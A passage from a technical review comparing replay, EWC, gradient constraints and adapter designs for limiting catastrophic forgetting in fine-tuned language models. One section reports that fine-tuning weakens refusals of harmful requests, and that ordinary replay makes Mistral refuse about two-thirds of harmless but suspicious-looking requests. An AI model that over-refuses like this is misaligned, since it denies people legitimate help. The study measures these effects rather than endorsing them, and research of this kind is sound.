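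| Constraint from 12 examples, refreshed every 8 updates | −2.10 | +0.33 | +1.94 | +0.47 | +0.64 | 3.8% |
| Constraint from 12 examples, refreshed every update | −0.52 | +0.46 | 0 | +0.33 | +0.27 | 3.8% |
| Constraint from 48 examples, refreshed every update | −0.60 | +0.24 | 0 | +0.34 | −0.02 | 4.3% |
| 10% replay | −6.74 | +0.28 | +3.74 | +1.16 | −1.56 | 98.4% |

All the constrained updates stayed within the preset tolerance, but the model still forgot nearly everything. Recomputing the gradient at every step preserved no more answers, so stale gradients weren't the main problem here. With 48 probe examples, even the average loss on the 12 test examples stayed flat, but the loss on a broader set of 96 old examples rose by 0.32, so damage can go undetected in a small sample.

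The three uncontrolled terms were larger under replay than under plain training. Replay worked because its downward effect on the old loss was even larger.

In a later experiment with the same new task, plain training made the model answer almost everything with a code letter. Across eight runs on 120 other old questions, 838 of 960 answers were just "A" or "B", including the answer to 101 + 13. The model was applying the new task's answer format to old questions, and may still have been able to add. Mistral was also an extreme case. Qwen2.5-7B kept 99.3% of its old answers under plain training, although its test consisted mostly of arithmetic.

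### Before or after the optimiser

A gradient constraint can act on the gradient before AdamW processes it, or on the weight change that AdamW produces. Ma and colleagues compared the two, again on Mistral with eight seeds. They also compared a single constraint based on the average of 48 old examples with four constraints, one each for facts, formats, translations and arithmetic. On the 120 extra questions, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, with no text after it.

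| Method | 23 old questions | 120 extra old questions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 5.4% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| One constraint, after AdamW | 7.1% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Four constraints, after AdamW | 70.7% | 24.3% | 93.6% |
| One constraint, before AdamW | 97.8% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| Four constraints, before AdamW | 96.7% | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| 10% replay | 97.8% | 74.0% | 93.8% |

Constraining the actual weight change worked far worse than constraining the gradient, even though a constraint on the gradient doesn't guarantee where the weights end up. If forbidden movement caused the forgetting, the constraint on the weight change should have worked better. The reason for the difference is unclear. A correction made before AdamW also enters the optimiser's running averages, so it influences later updates. When the researchers applied each version for one step from the same starting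 point, the old loss changed by similar amounts, which suggests that the difference builds up over many steps.

The best constraints were about as good as replay at the end of training, though one of the eight runs with four constraints before AdamW reached only 61.1% on the new task. They were less reliable during training. With one constraint before AdamW, accuracy on the 23 questions fell to 29.9% after 16 updates before recovering, compared with 91.3% at the same point with replay.

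In the earlier set of runs, a method that keeps the adapter's gradients out of directions used by old inputs saved 78.8% of the old answers. Riemer and colleagues' combination of a KL penalty and web text saved 72.8%, though with much less web text than they had used. When training was four times longer, replay still saved 97.3%, compared with 2.7% for plain training.

### Protected directions over three tasks

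The same researchers trained one Mistral adapter to classify news, then to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and then to extract information into a structured format. Each task had 512 training and 64 test examples. The table shows accuracy on each earlier task just after the adapter learned it and again at the end of the sequence, averaged over only two seeds. Task-GEM applies one gradient constraint per earlier task before the AdamW update.

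| Method | News | Sentiment | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 82.0 → 55.5 | 95.3 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| EWC | 82.0 → 53.9 | 93.8 → 78.1 | −21.9 |
| CLoRA | 82.8 → 50.0 | 93.8 → 91.4 | −17.6 |
| OPLoRA | 85.9 → 74.2 | 93.0 → 70.3 | −17.2 |
| Task-GEM | 82.0 → 68.8 | 95.3 → 77.3 | −15.6 |
| 10% replay | 82.0 → 81.3 | 93.8 → 92.2 | −1.2 |

All the methods scored at least 98% on the final task, so replay didn't reduce forgetting by making the model learn less. Under plain training, 83 of the 85 wrong answers were valid labels for the wrong category, so the errors weren't mainly a formatting problem.

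OPLoRA's projection kept practically all of the update out of the protected directions. But those directions came from the original weights, and the model learned to classify news in this format during later training, so the projection did not protect the ability the model forgot. CLoRA's random directions have no particular connection to either task.

The differences between the regularisers are too uncertain to rank them. CLoRA's BWT was −7.8 with one seed and −27.3 with the other, and OPLoRA's was −24.2 and −10.2. The researchers also used fixed settings, so a better-tuned EWC penalty might have helped. Replay's results, −3.1 and +0.8, were well above the rest with both seeds.

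### Replay can change the model more

Measuring changes in features requires a way to compare two sets of activations. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this by running the same inputs through both models. The activation vectors from one model form the rows of a matrix X, and those from the other form the rows of Y. After subtracting each column's mean, the linear version, as given in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), is

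CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose four inputs have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). If fine-tuning rotates them all by the same angle or doubles their lengths, CKA stays at 1. If it reduces the last two to (0, 0), CKA falls to 0.71. CKA therefore detects changes in how inputs relate to one another, and a value of 1 doesn't mean that every activation is the same.

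Ma and colleagues found that the adapter's weights moved further with replay than under plain training, and CKA with the original model was lower, yet the model kept more of its old behaviour. This contradicts the claim that less movement means less forgetting. However, they tracked the adapter's matrices A and B separately, and these can change while their product stays the same. They also measured CKA only in the last layer. According to *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning changes later layers most, so the rest of the model may have changed less.

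Some of the extra movement was probably improvement. Replay reduced the loss on old examples to below its starting level, and a model can't get better at those examples without changing how it processes them.

A model also doesn't have to stay close to its starting point throughout training to keep its old answers. Ma and colleagues replayed the same 228 old examples either evenly, only in the first half of training or only in the second. Mistral ended with 98.4% of its old answers after even replay, 96.7% after early replay and 97.8% after late replay. With late replay, loss on old data rose by an average of 1.0 at its peak before falling again. That rise would matter to anyone who stops training early, but it did little harm to the final model.

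Adding just 42 old examples to the 2,048 new ones preserved 84.2% of the model's old answers. Adding 108 preserved 97.3%, and adding 512 preserved 98.9%.

The training target for the old examples matters more. When Ma and colleagues replaced half of the ordinary loss on old answers with a KL penalty towards the base model, the share of answers saved fell from 98.4% to 95.1% at 10% replay, and from 84.2% to 79.9% at 2% replay. Training on correct answers can keep improving the model, while a KL penalty can only pull it back towards the base model. The comparison favours training on labels because the old questions had known answers, and it doesn't test adding a KL penalty while keeping the full ordinary loss.

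In a related experiment, Pythia, a smaller model, learned invented biographical facts and was then trained on new ones. Its final accuracy on the old facts was 17% without replay, 14% when it saw only the old questions, 70% with a KL penalty on the old answers, and about 79% when it trained on the old answers. Seeing the old questions helped only when training also specified how the model should answer them.

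The source of the text mattered just as much for Mistral. A KL penalty on old examples saved 79.3% of its answers, while one on general web text saved 11.4%.

### Where replay made exact answers worse

Replay's advantage depended on the new task. In one variation, where the model described a review's sentiment in a full sentence instead of a code letter, plain training kept 99.4% of the exact answers to the 120 extra questions and replay kept 90.4%. On the original 23 questions, replay kept 100% and plain training kept 47.8%. There were only four seeds, and one run at 65.8% caused most of replay's loss on the extra questions.

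Replay also lowered exact-answer accuracy when the new task was structured extraction. On one set of 60 questions, 99.6% of the answers had the right content but only 82.1% matched exactly. On the other set, content accuracy also fell, from 96.3% under plain training to 86.3% with replay.

The replayed examples used the same plain prompts as the 23 questions, while the extra questions used a chat format. Replay may have strengthened the old style of answering at the expense of the chat style. Another possible cause, which Ma and colleagues mention but didn't test separately, is that training taught the model when to stop on the new examples but not on the replayed ones.

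### Evidence that stable features help

Other experiments do link stable features to retention. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* attributes LoRA's low forgetting in BERT to its frozen backbone. Average forgetting was 13.2% when only BERT's last layer was trainable, 5.2% when that layer's attention matrices were also frozen, and 3.1% when only the classifier was trained, which is close to LoRA's 2.6%.

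The study describes this as a sharp drop once more than about 95% of the parameters are frozen. But the drop comes between two settings that differ in whether the last layer's attention is trainable, so the type of parameter may matter more than the percentage. The results for these settings also omit accuracy on the new tasks, so some models may have forgotten less because they learned less.

The same study averaged the activations of GPT-2 and RoBERTa for each task and measured the cosine similarity between tasks. In GPT-2, the similarity was 0.999 with a frozen backbone, fell steadily as more layers were unfrozen, and was 0.894 after full fine-tuning. In RoBERTa, it was 0.93 with a frozen backbone and 0.64 after full fine-tuning. Separate RoBERTa runs showed 1.7% forgetting with LoRA and 24.2% with full fine-tuning.

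This fits the idea that freezing preserves features that the tasks share. However, two tasks can stay similar to each other while both move away from the original model. Penalties that made updates orthogonal hardly affected the similarity between tasks, which stayed at about 0.978 whatever their strength. In BERT, making EWC's penalty on weight movement 50 times stronger reduced forgetting only from 16.4% to 15.5%.

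The strongest evidence linking forgetting to changes in features comes from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), feature similarity (CKA) after the first epoch predicted how much ability each run would retain by the end, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The distance the weights moved was less informative. Training only the last block at a high learning rate changed the weights more than full fine-tuning at a lower rate, but the model retained 83.8% of its original accuracy on other tasks, compared with 22.3% after full fine-tuning. The early prediction may depend on the training schedule, since a typical run made 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch.

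Reinforcement learning shows a similar pattern. In *RL's Razor*, the features of models trained this way kept a similarity of 0.94 to the base model's on random Wikipedia paragraphs, measured with a local variant of CKA. Supervised fine-tuning changed the features much more and caused more forgetting at comparable task performance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning also preserved more of the internal circuits of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the model learned the new task more slowly, which may partly explain its better retention.

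These results can be reconciled with the replay experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't train the model to keep its old abilities, so larger changes to its features are more likely to damage them. Replay trains the model to keep those abilities, so a large change can be harmless or even useful. This explanation is an inference, because Ma and colleagues compared CKA and retention with and without replay but didn't test whether CKA still predicts forgetting when training includes replay.

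### Preserved geometry and retention

Li and colleagues tested whether preserving the geometry of the weights protects old abilities. Some adapters, such as OFT, rotate the weights, which preserves the angles between the rows of each matrix. Hyperspherical energy, one summary of those angles, is the sum of the inverse distances between all pairs of rows after each row is scaled to length 1.

Ordinary LoRA preserved this geometry almost as well, despite having no constraint requiring it to. With the largest adapters, average hyperspherical energy changed by less than 0.01% under all six methods, but the amount of forgetting differed considerably. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on code, for example, its loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.025 with OFT and 0.011 with LoRA.

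The comparison between LoRA and PiSSA, which initialises its adapters from the strongest components of each weight matrix, is even less favourable to the assumption. When the largest adapters were trained on mathematics with Llama, PiSSA changed the angles between rows less than LoRA did, and changed the weights less overall, by 1.1% of their original size compared with 3.7%. Yet PiSSA forgot more with every seed, and its loss rose by an average of 0.065, compared with 0.049 for LoRA. It didn't learn more mathematics, scoring 70.3% on GSM8K compared with LoRA's 71.9%.

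The location of the change mattered more than its size. Li and colleagues divided each matrix's singular components into the strongest, middle and weakest thirds, then restored the original directions in one third at a time. Restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting most for all six methods, sometimes even when it changed the matrix less than restoring the other thirds did. For LoRA on Llama, it removed about half of the rise in loss, while restoring the middle third increased the loss.

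This supports protecting the strongest pretrained directions, as OPLoRA does, but doing so can greatly weaken the new skill. Restoring those directions lowered LoRA's accuracy on mathematics by 27 points on Llama but by only 1 point on Qwen. The new skill and the damage can lie in the same directions, depending on the model.

### Which versions of the assumption survive

Limiting changes to a model's outputs can provably limit forgetting. At each position in an old answer, the model gives every possible token a score and picks the highest. Ma and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same if, at every position, each score changes by less than half the winning token's lead over the runner-up. With scores of 5.0 and 4.2, the lead is 0.8, so changes of less than 0.4 can't alter the choice. A low average loss doesn't guarantee that the answers stay the same, because the condition must hold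 for every token of every answer.

The PiSSA and CLIP results contradict the claim that total weight movement determines forgetting. Limiting movement in chosen directions can limit forgetting if those directions matter to the ability being protected and the method accounts for changes during training. A developer can't assume that the ability has been protected just because a constraint has been met.

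Changes in a model's features seem to be a useful warning sign of forgetting when training uses only new data. If the loss also includes old examples, the model can keep its old answers even as its features change, and a penalty that holds those features fixed could prevent changes that help it do so.

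## Replay and regularisation compared directly

In Ma and colleagues' three-task experiment, replay preserved earlier tasks far better than EWC or any of the constraints on updates. Several other groups have compared replay and regularisation, but their results disagree, partly because many of the comparisons differ in more than the method.

### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison of replay and regularisation should use the same trainable parameters for both. LoRA and full fine-tuning cause different amounts of forgetting even without either method, so a test of replay on the whole model against a penalty on an adapter cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of using LoRA.

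A fair comparison also requires tuning both methods equally. With replay, the researcher chooses the share of old examples, and with a penalty, its strength λ. Each choice balances learning the new task against retaining old abilities. Trying five values for one method and only one for the other gives the first an advantage. The learning rate matters too, because the best rate may differ between the two methods.

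The models should then be compared at equal performance on the target task, which in practice means comparing frontiers. Both methods should also start from the same base model. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser, in about 29,000 fine-tuning runs. For a 60-million-parameter model, Muon gave the better frontier after 2.4 billion tokens of pretraining, but AdamW gave the better one after longer pretraining. Muon had the lower pretraining loss throughout. These experiments used full fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about LoRA.

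Researchers also need to state what each method requires. Replay seems to need less disk space than EWC, but if a contract forbids keeping customers' text, replay from a stored buffer isn't an option, however well it performs.

Finally, both methods must face the same kind of forgetting, because a good BWT score doesn't show which one better protects the base model.

Many published tables compare methods that train different numbers of parameters. In results for the T5 text-classification sequences, replay and EWC often train all the model's parameters, while the LoRA methods train a small fraction. This difference probably explains part of why EWC scores far below O-LoRA on the standard sequence.

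The same problem affects a comparison on TRACE. Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2026), in *Sculpting Subspaces*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the eight tasks and plotted learning against backward transfer for each method:

| Method | Parameters trained | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | Three learning rates |
| Replay | 100% | Buffers of 5%, 10% and 15% of earlier data |
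| One LoRA adapter for all tasks | 3% | Three ranks |
| O-LoRA | 1% | Three ranks, plus two other penalty strengths |
| OSFT | 56% | Three average ranks |

Nayak and colleagues propose OSFT, which splits each weight matrix into singular components, freezes those with the largest singular values, and trains the rest while keeping the updates perpendicular to the frozen directions. It freezes more components in layers whose outputs closely resemble their inputs. It measures this resemblance on data from the previous task.

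OSFT had the best frontier, which favours a weight constraint over replay, but neither method used LoRA. The replay runs varied only the buffer size, whereas the full fine-tuning runs covered a hundredfold range of learning rates. A lower learning rate might have improved replay's frontier. The gap between replay and O-LoRA is even harder to interpret because replay trained about a hundred times as many parameters.

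### Replay and EWC on the same adapter

In *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a much cleaner comparison. They trained GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on eight kinds of text in turn, including encyclopaedia articles, medical abstracts, novels and film reviews, with 200,000 tokens of each. Every run used a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same attention matrices.

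For replay, they kept 16 sequences from each finished domain and trained on the buffer at every fourth step. For EWC, they estimated Fisher values from 64 sequences after each domain and tried three penalty strengths. The table shows the average change in perplexity from the pretrained model, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Each domain, just after training on it | Earlier domains, at the end |
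|---|---|---|
| LoRA | −24.3% | +11.7% |
| LoRA with EWC, weak | −24.1% | +3.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, medium | −21.5% | −5.3% |
| LoRA with EWC, strong | −14.7% | −11.7% |
| LoRA with replay | −22.4% | −13.7% |

Replay did better than the medium and strong penalties on both measures. The weak penalty allowed slightly more learning than replay, but performance on the earlier domains ended up worse than before any training. Interpolating between the weak and medium penalties gives a change of about −2% on earlier domains at the same level of learning as replay, which gave −13.7%.

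The last column depends on both how much the model learned and how much it then forgot. Between the end of training on a typical earlier domain and the end of the sequence, perplexity on that domain rose by roughly 11% with replay and about 4% with the strong EWC penalty. The EWC model therefore forgot less of what it had learned, but it had learned so much less that the replay model still had lower perplexity at the end.

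This is good evidence for replay on a small, old model, although Yao and colleagues give no error bars for the replay and EWC runs and tried only one replay schedule. Without replay, lowering the learning rate to about a third of the usual rate didn't prevent forgetting, and ordinary LoRA ended with perplexity on the earlier domains 14.0% above its original level.

Celik and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the eight TRACE tasks, with EWC ahead of replay. They applied both methods to LoRA adapters on Gemma 3 12B, with a replay buffer of 1,000 examples. At the end of the sequence, EWC had an average score of 0.26 and replay had 0.15. EWC's backward transfer was also better, at −0.10 compared with −0.18.

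They then tried six combinations of learning rate and training length for each method. With the selected settings, task scores averaged about 0.25 for EWC and 0.18 for replay, so this tuning narrowed the gap but didn't close it. They didn't tune the strength of the EWC penalty or the size of the replay buffer, the settings that most directly affect retention.

Celik and colleagues' results table gives replay a score of 0.15, which is odd because a LoRA adapter with no protection scored 0.16. Their text gives replay 0.31 instead, which would put it ahead of EWC. In Ning and colleagues' experiments on the same tasks, with an older Gemma model, replay did far better than unprotected LoRA and slightly better than EWC.

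Even if the table is right, neither method was worth using in this experiment, because the base model scored 0.29 without any fine-tuning. O-LoRA scored only 0.15, though it did best on TRACE with Gemma in Ning and colleagues' study. TreeLoRA, which organises adapters by the similarity of the tasks' gradients, scored 0.39. Implementation and settings seem to affect these rankings at least as much as the type of method.

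### A different adapter instead of a buffer

Yao and colleagues mainly propose a different adapter, GAIN, which multiplies the existing weights by trainable factors instead of adding a new matrix. For example, a factor of 1.05 changes a row of the original matrix from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1.05). A larger version, GAIN-FFN, also rescales the features inside each feed-forward layer. It trains 230,000 parameters on GPT-2 Large, compared with 737,000 for the LoRA adapter.

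GAIN-FFN reduced perplexity on earlier domains by 13.4% without storing any old text, nearly matching the 13.7% reduction from LoRA with replay. However, GAIN-FFN improved less on new domains, by an average of 17.3% compared with 22.4%. Adding replay to GAIN-FFN raised the improvement on earlier domains to 15.1% but lowered the improvement on new ones to 16.1%.

The two methods no longer tie when they learn similar amounts. In separate runs, Yao and colleagues tripled GAIN-FFN's learning rate. Its improvement on new domains rose to 21.9%, but its improvement on earlier domains fell to 6.7%, about half of what LoRA with replay achieved. These runs also used a different domain order, but order had little effect on GAIN-FFN at its usual learning rate.

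GAIN-FFN compares well with other methods that store no old text. It beat the strongest EWC penalty on both learning and retention. It also improved performance on earlier domains by 7% to 13% across five models with up to 70 billion parameters, whereas ordinary LoRA reduced it by 18% to 36%. Yao and colleagues tested replay and EWC only on GPT-2 Large, so those comparisons may not hold for larger models.

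Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They argue that LoRA forgets because adding BA can take a matrix's outputs outside its column space (the set of vectors the original matrix can produce), which rescaling can't do. But the attention matrices in these experiments are square, and trained square matrices usually have full rank. A full-rank square matrix can already produce every vector of the right length, so adding BA can't take its outputs outside that set.

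GAIN-FFN's failures also count against this explanation. At ten times the usual learning rate, it made performance on earlier domains 13.5% worse, although it was still only rescaling the original weights. The results at different learning rates suggest that it may normally cause little forgetting because the change it makes is small and restricted.

### One hundred tasks in a row

Most sequences in this research have between three and fifteen tasks. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a hundred. This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who developed GeRe. Each task was a set of questions and answers to memorise. One dataset had 10,000 random pairs of symbols, another 10,000 questions about fictional topics, and a third 5,000 real questions that the model had failed to answer beforehand.

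They tested all sixteen combinations of four mechanisms, with three runs of each:

- **Replay.** Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model generates 300 examples. The new model trains to match the copy's next-token probabilities on them.
- **A penalty on predictions.** The model also has to stay close to the copy's predictions on the new task's own text.
- **A penalty on weights.** Synaptic intelligence (SI) resembles EWC, but it estimates each parameter's importance from how much that parameter contributed to reducing the loss during earlier training.
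- **Merging.** After each task, the adapter becomes part of the frozen weights and a new adapter takes its place. Without merging, one adapter learns all hundred tasks.

The table shows how many percentage points each mechanism added to final accuracy over all hundred tasks, averaged over the eight combinations of the other three.

| Mechanism | Random symbols | Fictional topics | Real questions |
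|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | +9.5 | +18.5 | +19.3 |
| Merging | +5.9 | +14.9 | +20.5 |
| Penalty on predictions | +5.7 | +5.0 | +3.7 |
| Penalty on weights | +0.3 | +5.8 | +6.3 |

Replay helped more than either penalty on every dataset. These averages include combinations of several mechanisms, but each mechanism's effect alone can be calculated from the published effects. Replay alone added about 3, 6 and 11 points on the three datasets. SI alone added less than one point on the first two and about 3 on the third.

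None of these gains is large, and the best single mechanism left accuracy at 4.2%, 7.5% and 12.5%. Replay and merging worked much better together. Their separate gains on the real questions add up to 13.9 points, but combining them gained 46.9. The corresponding figures are 3.9 and 15.6 points for random symbols, and 7.7 and 31.0 for fictional topics.

One possible reason is that a single low-rank adapter has limited capacity to hold all hundred tasks, whereas a series of merged adapters can add up to a weight change of much higher rank. This would fit the finding in *Beyond Endpoint Scores* that higher ranks retain more when training includes replay. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation by varying the rank in their main experiment.

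The effect of the weight penalty depended on the data and on merging. For random symbols, SI raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points with a single adapter but lowered it by 2.7 points with merging. Zhang and colleagues point out that SI's importance values belong to the entries of the old A and B matrices. After merging, the penalty applies those values to a new adapter whose entries have different functions. On the other two datasets, SI raised accuracy by about 6 points with or without merging.

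The penalty on predictions was partly redundant with replay. On the real questions, it raised accuracy by an average of 14.0 points without replay but lowered it by 6.6 points with replay. The best combination on those questions was replay, merging and SI, with 54.8% accuracy. All four mechanisms together averaged 34.9% over the three datasets, compared with 1.2% for ordinary fine-tuning, and were among the three best combinations on each dataset.

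These results support using replay and regularisation together, but the comparison between the two methods was uneven. When selecting settings, Zhang and colleagues tried four versions of replay but only one each of SI and EWC. Their replay also includes a form of regularisation, because the model learns to match the old model's probabilities rather than fixed answers.

The combinations slowed forgetting but did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues counted how many later tasks it took for accuracy on an earlier task to fall below half its initial level. It took one or two with ordinary fine-tuning. It took 4, 6 and 11 with the best single mechanism, and 19, 32 and 44 with the best combinations.

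All the methods also lost a lot of accuracy on general tests of mathematics and knowledge. O-LoRA kept considerably more general ability than merging on two of the datasets, although it preserved performance on the hundred tasks only slightly better. The choice of method might therefore depend on whether a developer cares more about backbone forgetting or about performance on every task.

### One buffer with two kinds of loss

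Replay and regularisation can use the same old examples, which allowed Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, to separate the effect of the examples from that of the loss. They trained rank-16 adapters on three TRACE tasks (code completion, German summaries and science questions) and measured whether the models still refused harmful requests.

The buffer held 500 examples, one for every ten examples of the current task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. In ordinary replay, the model trained on these responses, while in the alternative it trained only to match the base model's logits (the scores behind its next-token probabilities) on the same text. The table shows averages over three task orders.

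| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| New tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Ordinary replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

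Logit matching preserved the base model's behaviour better than ordinary replay. Ordinary replay made both models safer than they had been at the start, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the difficult harmless requests. Llama already refused most of those, so the increase in refusals is clearer on an easier set, where its refusal rate rose from 4.8% to 24.9% with ordinary replay but was 4.5% with logit matching.

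Which loss is better depends on whether the base model's behaviour is worth keeping. Mistral answered half of the harmful requests before any fine-tuning, and matching its logits preserved that fault. The mix of requests in the buffer also affected the results. In the two task orders tested, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's refusal rate on harmless requests by 11 to 15 percentage points, but raised the rate at which it answered harmful ones by 1 to 6 points.

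The choice of loss hardly affected performance on the new tasks. Mistral's final code scores ranged from 53.2 to 54.1 across all methods. Average forgetting of earlier tasks was at most 2.3 points without replay and at most 1.2 points with it, so these sequences are a weak test of which method better protects earlier tasks.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado checked that the contrast wasn't due to replay's extra training steps. A control run with the same batches and number of updates, but no loss on the buffer, behaved much like ordinary fine-tuning. The contrast also held over three random seeds. However, other language models judged all the answers, and nobody checked their judgements by hand.

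They also tried SafeLoRA, which needs no buffer. It projects some of the adapter's updates onto directions found by comparing the model's weights before and after its original instruction tuning. On Llama, it reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 38.3% to 20.3%, but refusals of harmless ones rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. On Mistral, the standard setting didn't help, but a stricter one reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 77.5% to 50.4% in one task order. They didn't tune SafeLoRA for each model or measure its effect on the new tasks, so we can't conclude from these results that replay is better.

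### Four penalties that tied

If replay isn't possible, the choice of penalty may matter less than the adapter's settings. In *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026) compared four penalties on a 0.6-billion-parameter model that searches a library of 34,396 skills, each a set of written instructions that an AI agent can load for a task. They trained the model mostly on synthetic tasks and measured how many of the correct skills appeared in its first ten results.

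The four penalties were plain L2 and EWC on the weights, one that kept the skills' internal vectors close to the originals, and a KL penalty on the model's rankings. With the full training set, each raised the score on new synthetic tasks from 53.4% to between 60.7% and 60.8%. With each penalty, the score fell from 54.9% to 54.0% on one set of real tasks and stayed at 85.0% on another.

Ordinary LoRA with rank 16 reached only 57.7% on the synthetic tasks, and its score on the second set of real tasks fell from 85.0% to 65.0%. The penalties alone may not explain why the penalised models forgot less, because those models also had half the rank and a quarter of the learning rate, and trained only the attention matrices. In a further test, Murtaza and colleagues found that rank had the largest effect on retention and that the strength of the feature penalty had only a minor one.

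The four penalties may therefore have tied because none of them had much effect. Testing this would require an unpenalised adapter with the same low rank and learning rate. The two sets of real tasks also contain only 21 and 10 tasks, although the penalised models kept their performance on six larger search benchmarks. These experiments didn't include replay, so they can't show whether old examples would have helped more.

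### The comparisons side by side

The table covers the comparisons on language models, including those from earlier sections. "Better" refers to retention unless the entry mentions learning.

| Study | What was compared | Kind of forgetting | Which did better | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Replay and EWC on the same LoRA adapter | Earlier domains | Replay | Only GPT-2 Large, with no error bars |
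| Yao and colleagues | LoRA with replay and GAIN-FFN without it | Earlier domains | A tie, but replay learned more | Only GPT-2 Large |
| Celik and colleagues | Replay and EWC with LoRA on TRACE | Earlier tasks | EWC | Buffer size and penalty strength not tuned, and conflicting figures for replay |
| Nayak and colleagues | Replay and OSFT on TRACE | Earlier tasks | OSFT | Neither used LoRA |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generated replay, SI and a penalty on predictions over 100 tasks | Earlier tasks | Replay, and combinations with merging did best | More versions of replay tried |
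| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Ordinary replay and logit matching on one buffer | Backbone (safety) | Logit matching stayed closer to the base model, while replay gave fewer harmful answers | Both used the buffer |
| Murtaza and colleagues | Four penalties, without replay | Backbone | A tie | The unpenalised adapter had a higher rank and learning rate |
| Ma and colleagues | Replay and constraints on weights or gradients | Both | Replay over three tasks, but a near tie with the best gradient constraints after one | Two seeds for the three-task test, with fixed settings |
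| Riemer and colleagues | Web-text replay and a KL penalty on new text | Backbone | About equal at the same level of learning, and better together | The learning rate may have been too high for the larger models |
| Marek and colleagues | Next-token replay and a KL penalty on old or similar text | Backbone | KL penalty | Full fine-tuning, and both used replay text |
| Lin and Sun | "Replay" and PRISM's shape penalty | Backbone | The penalty, clearly in only one of four cases | The "replay" used text from the new task |
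| *GeRe* | General text with and without a feature penalty | Both | The combination on MMLU, with a near tie on earlier tasks under LoRA | Only one test of general ability |
| Ning and colleagues | Replay, EWC, O-LoRA and a feature penalty on TRACE | Earlier tasks | O-LoRA, with replay slightly ahead of EWC | O-LoRA used a separate adapter for each task |
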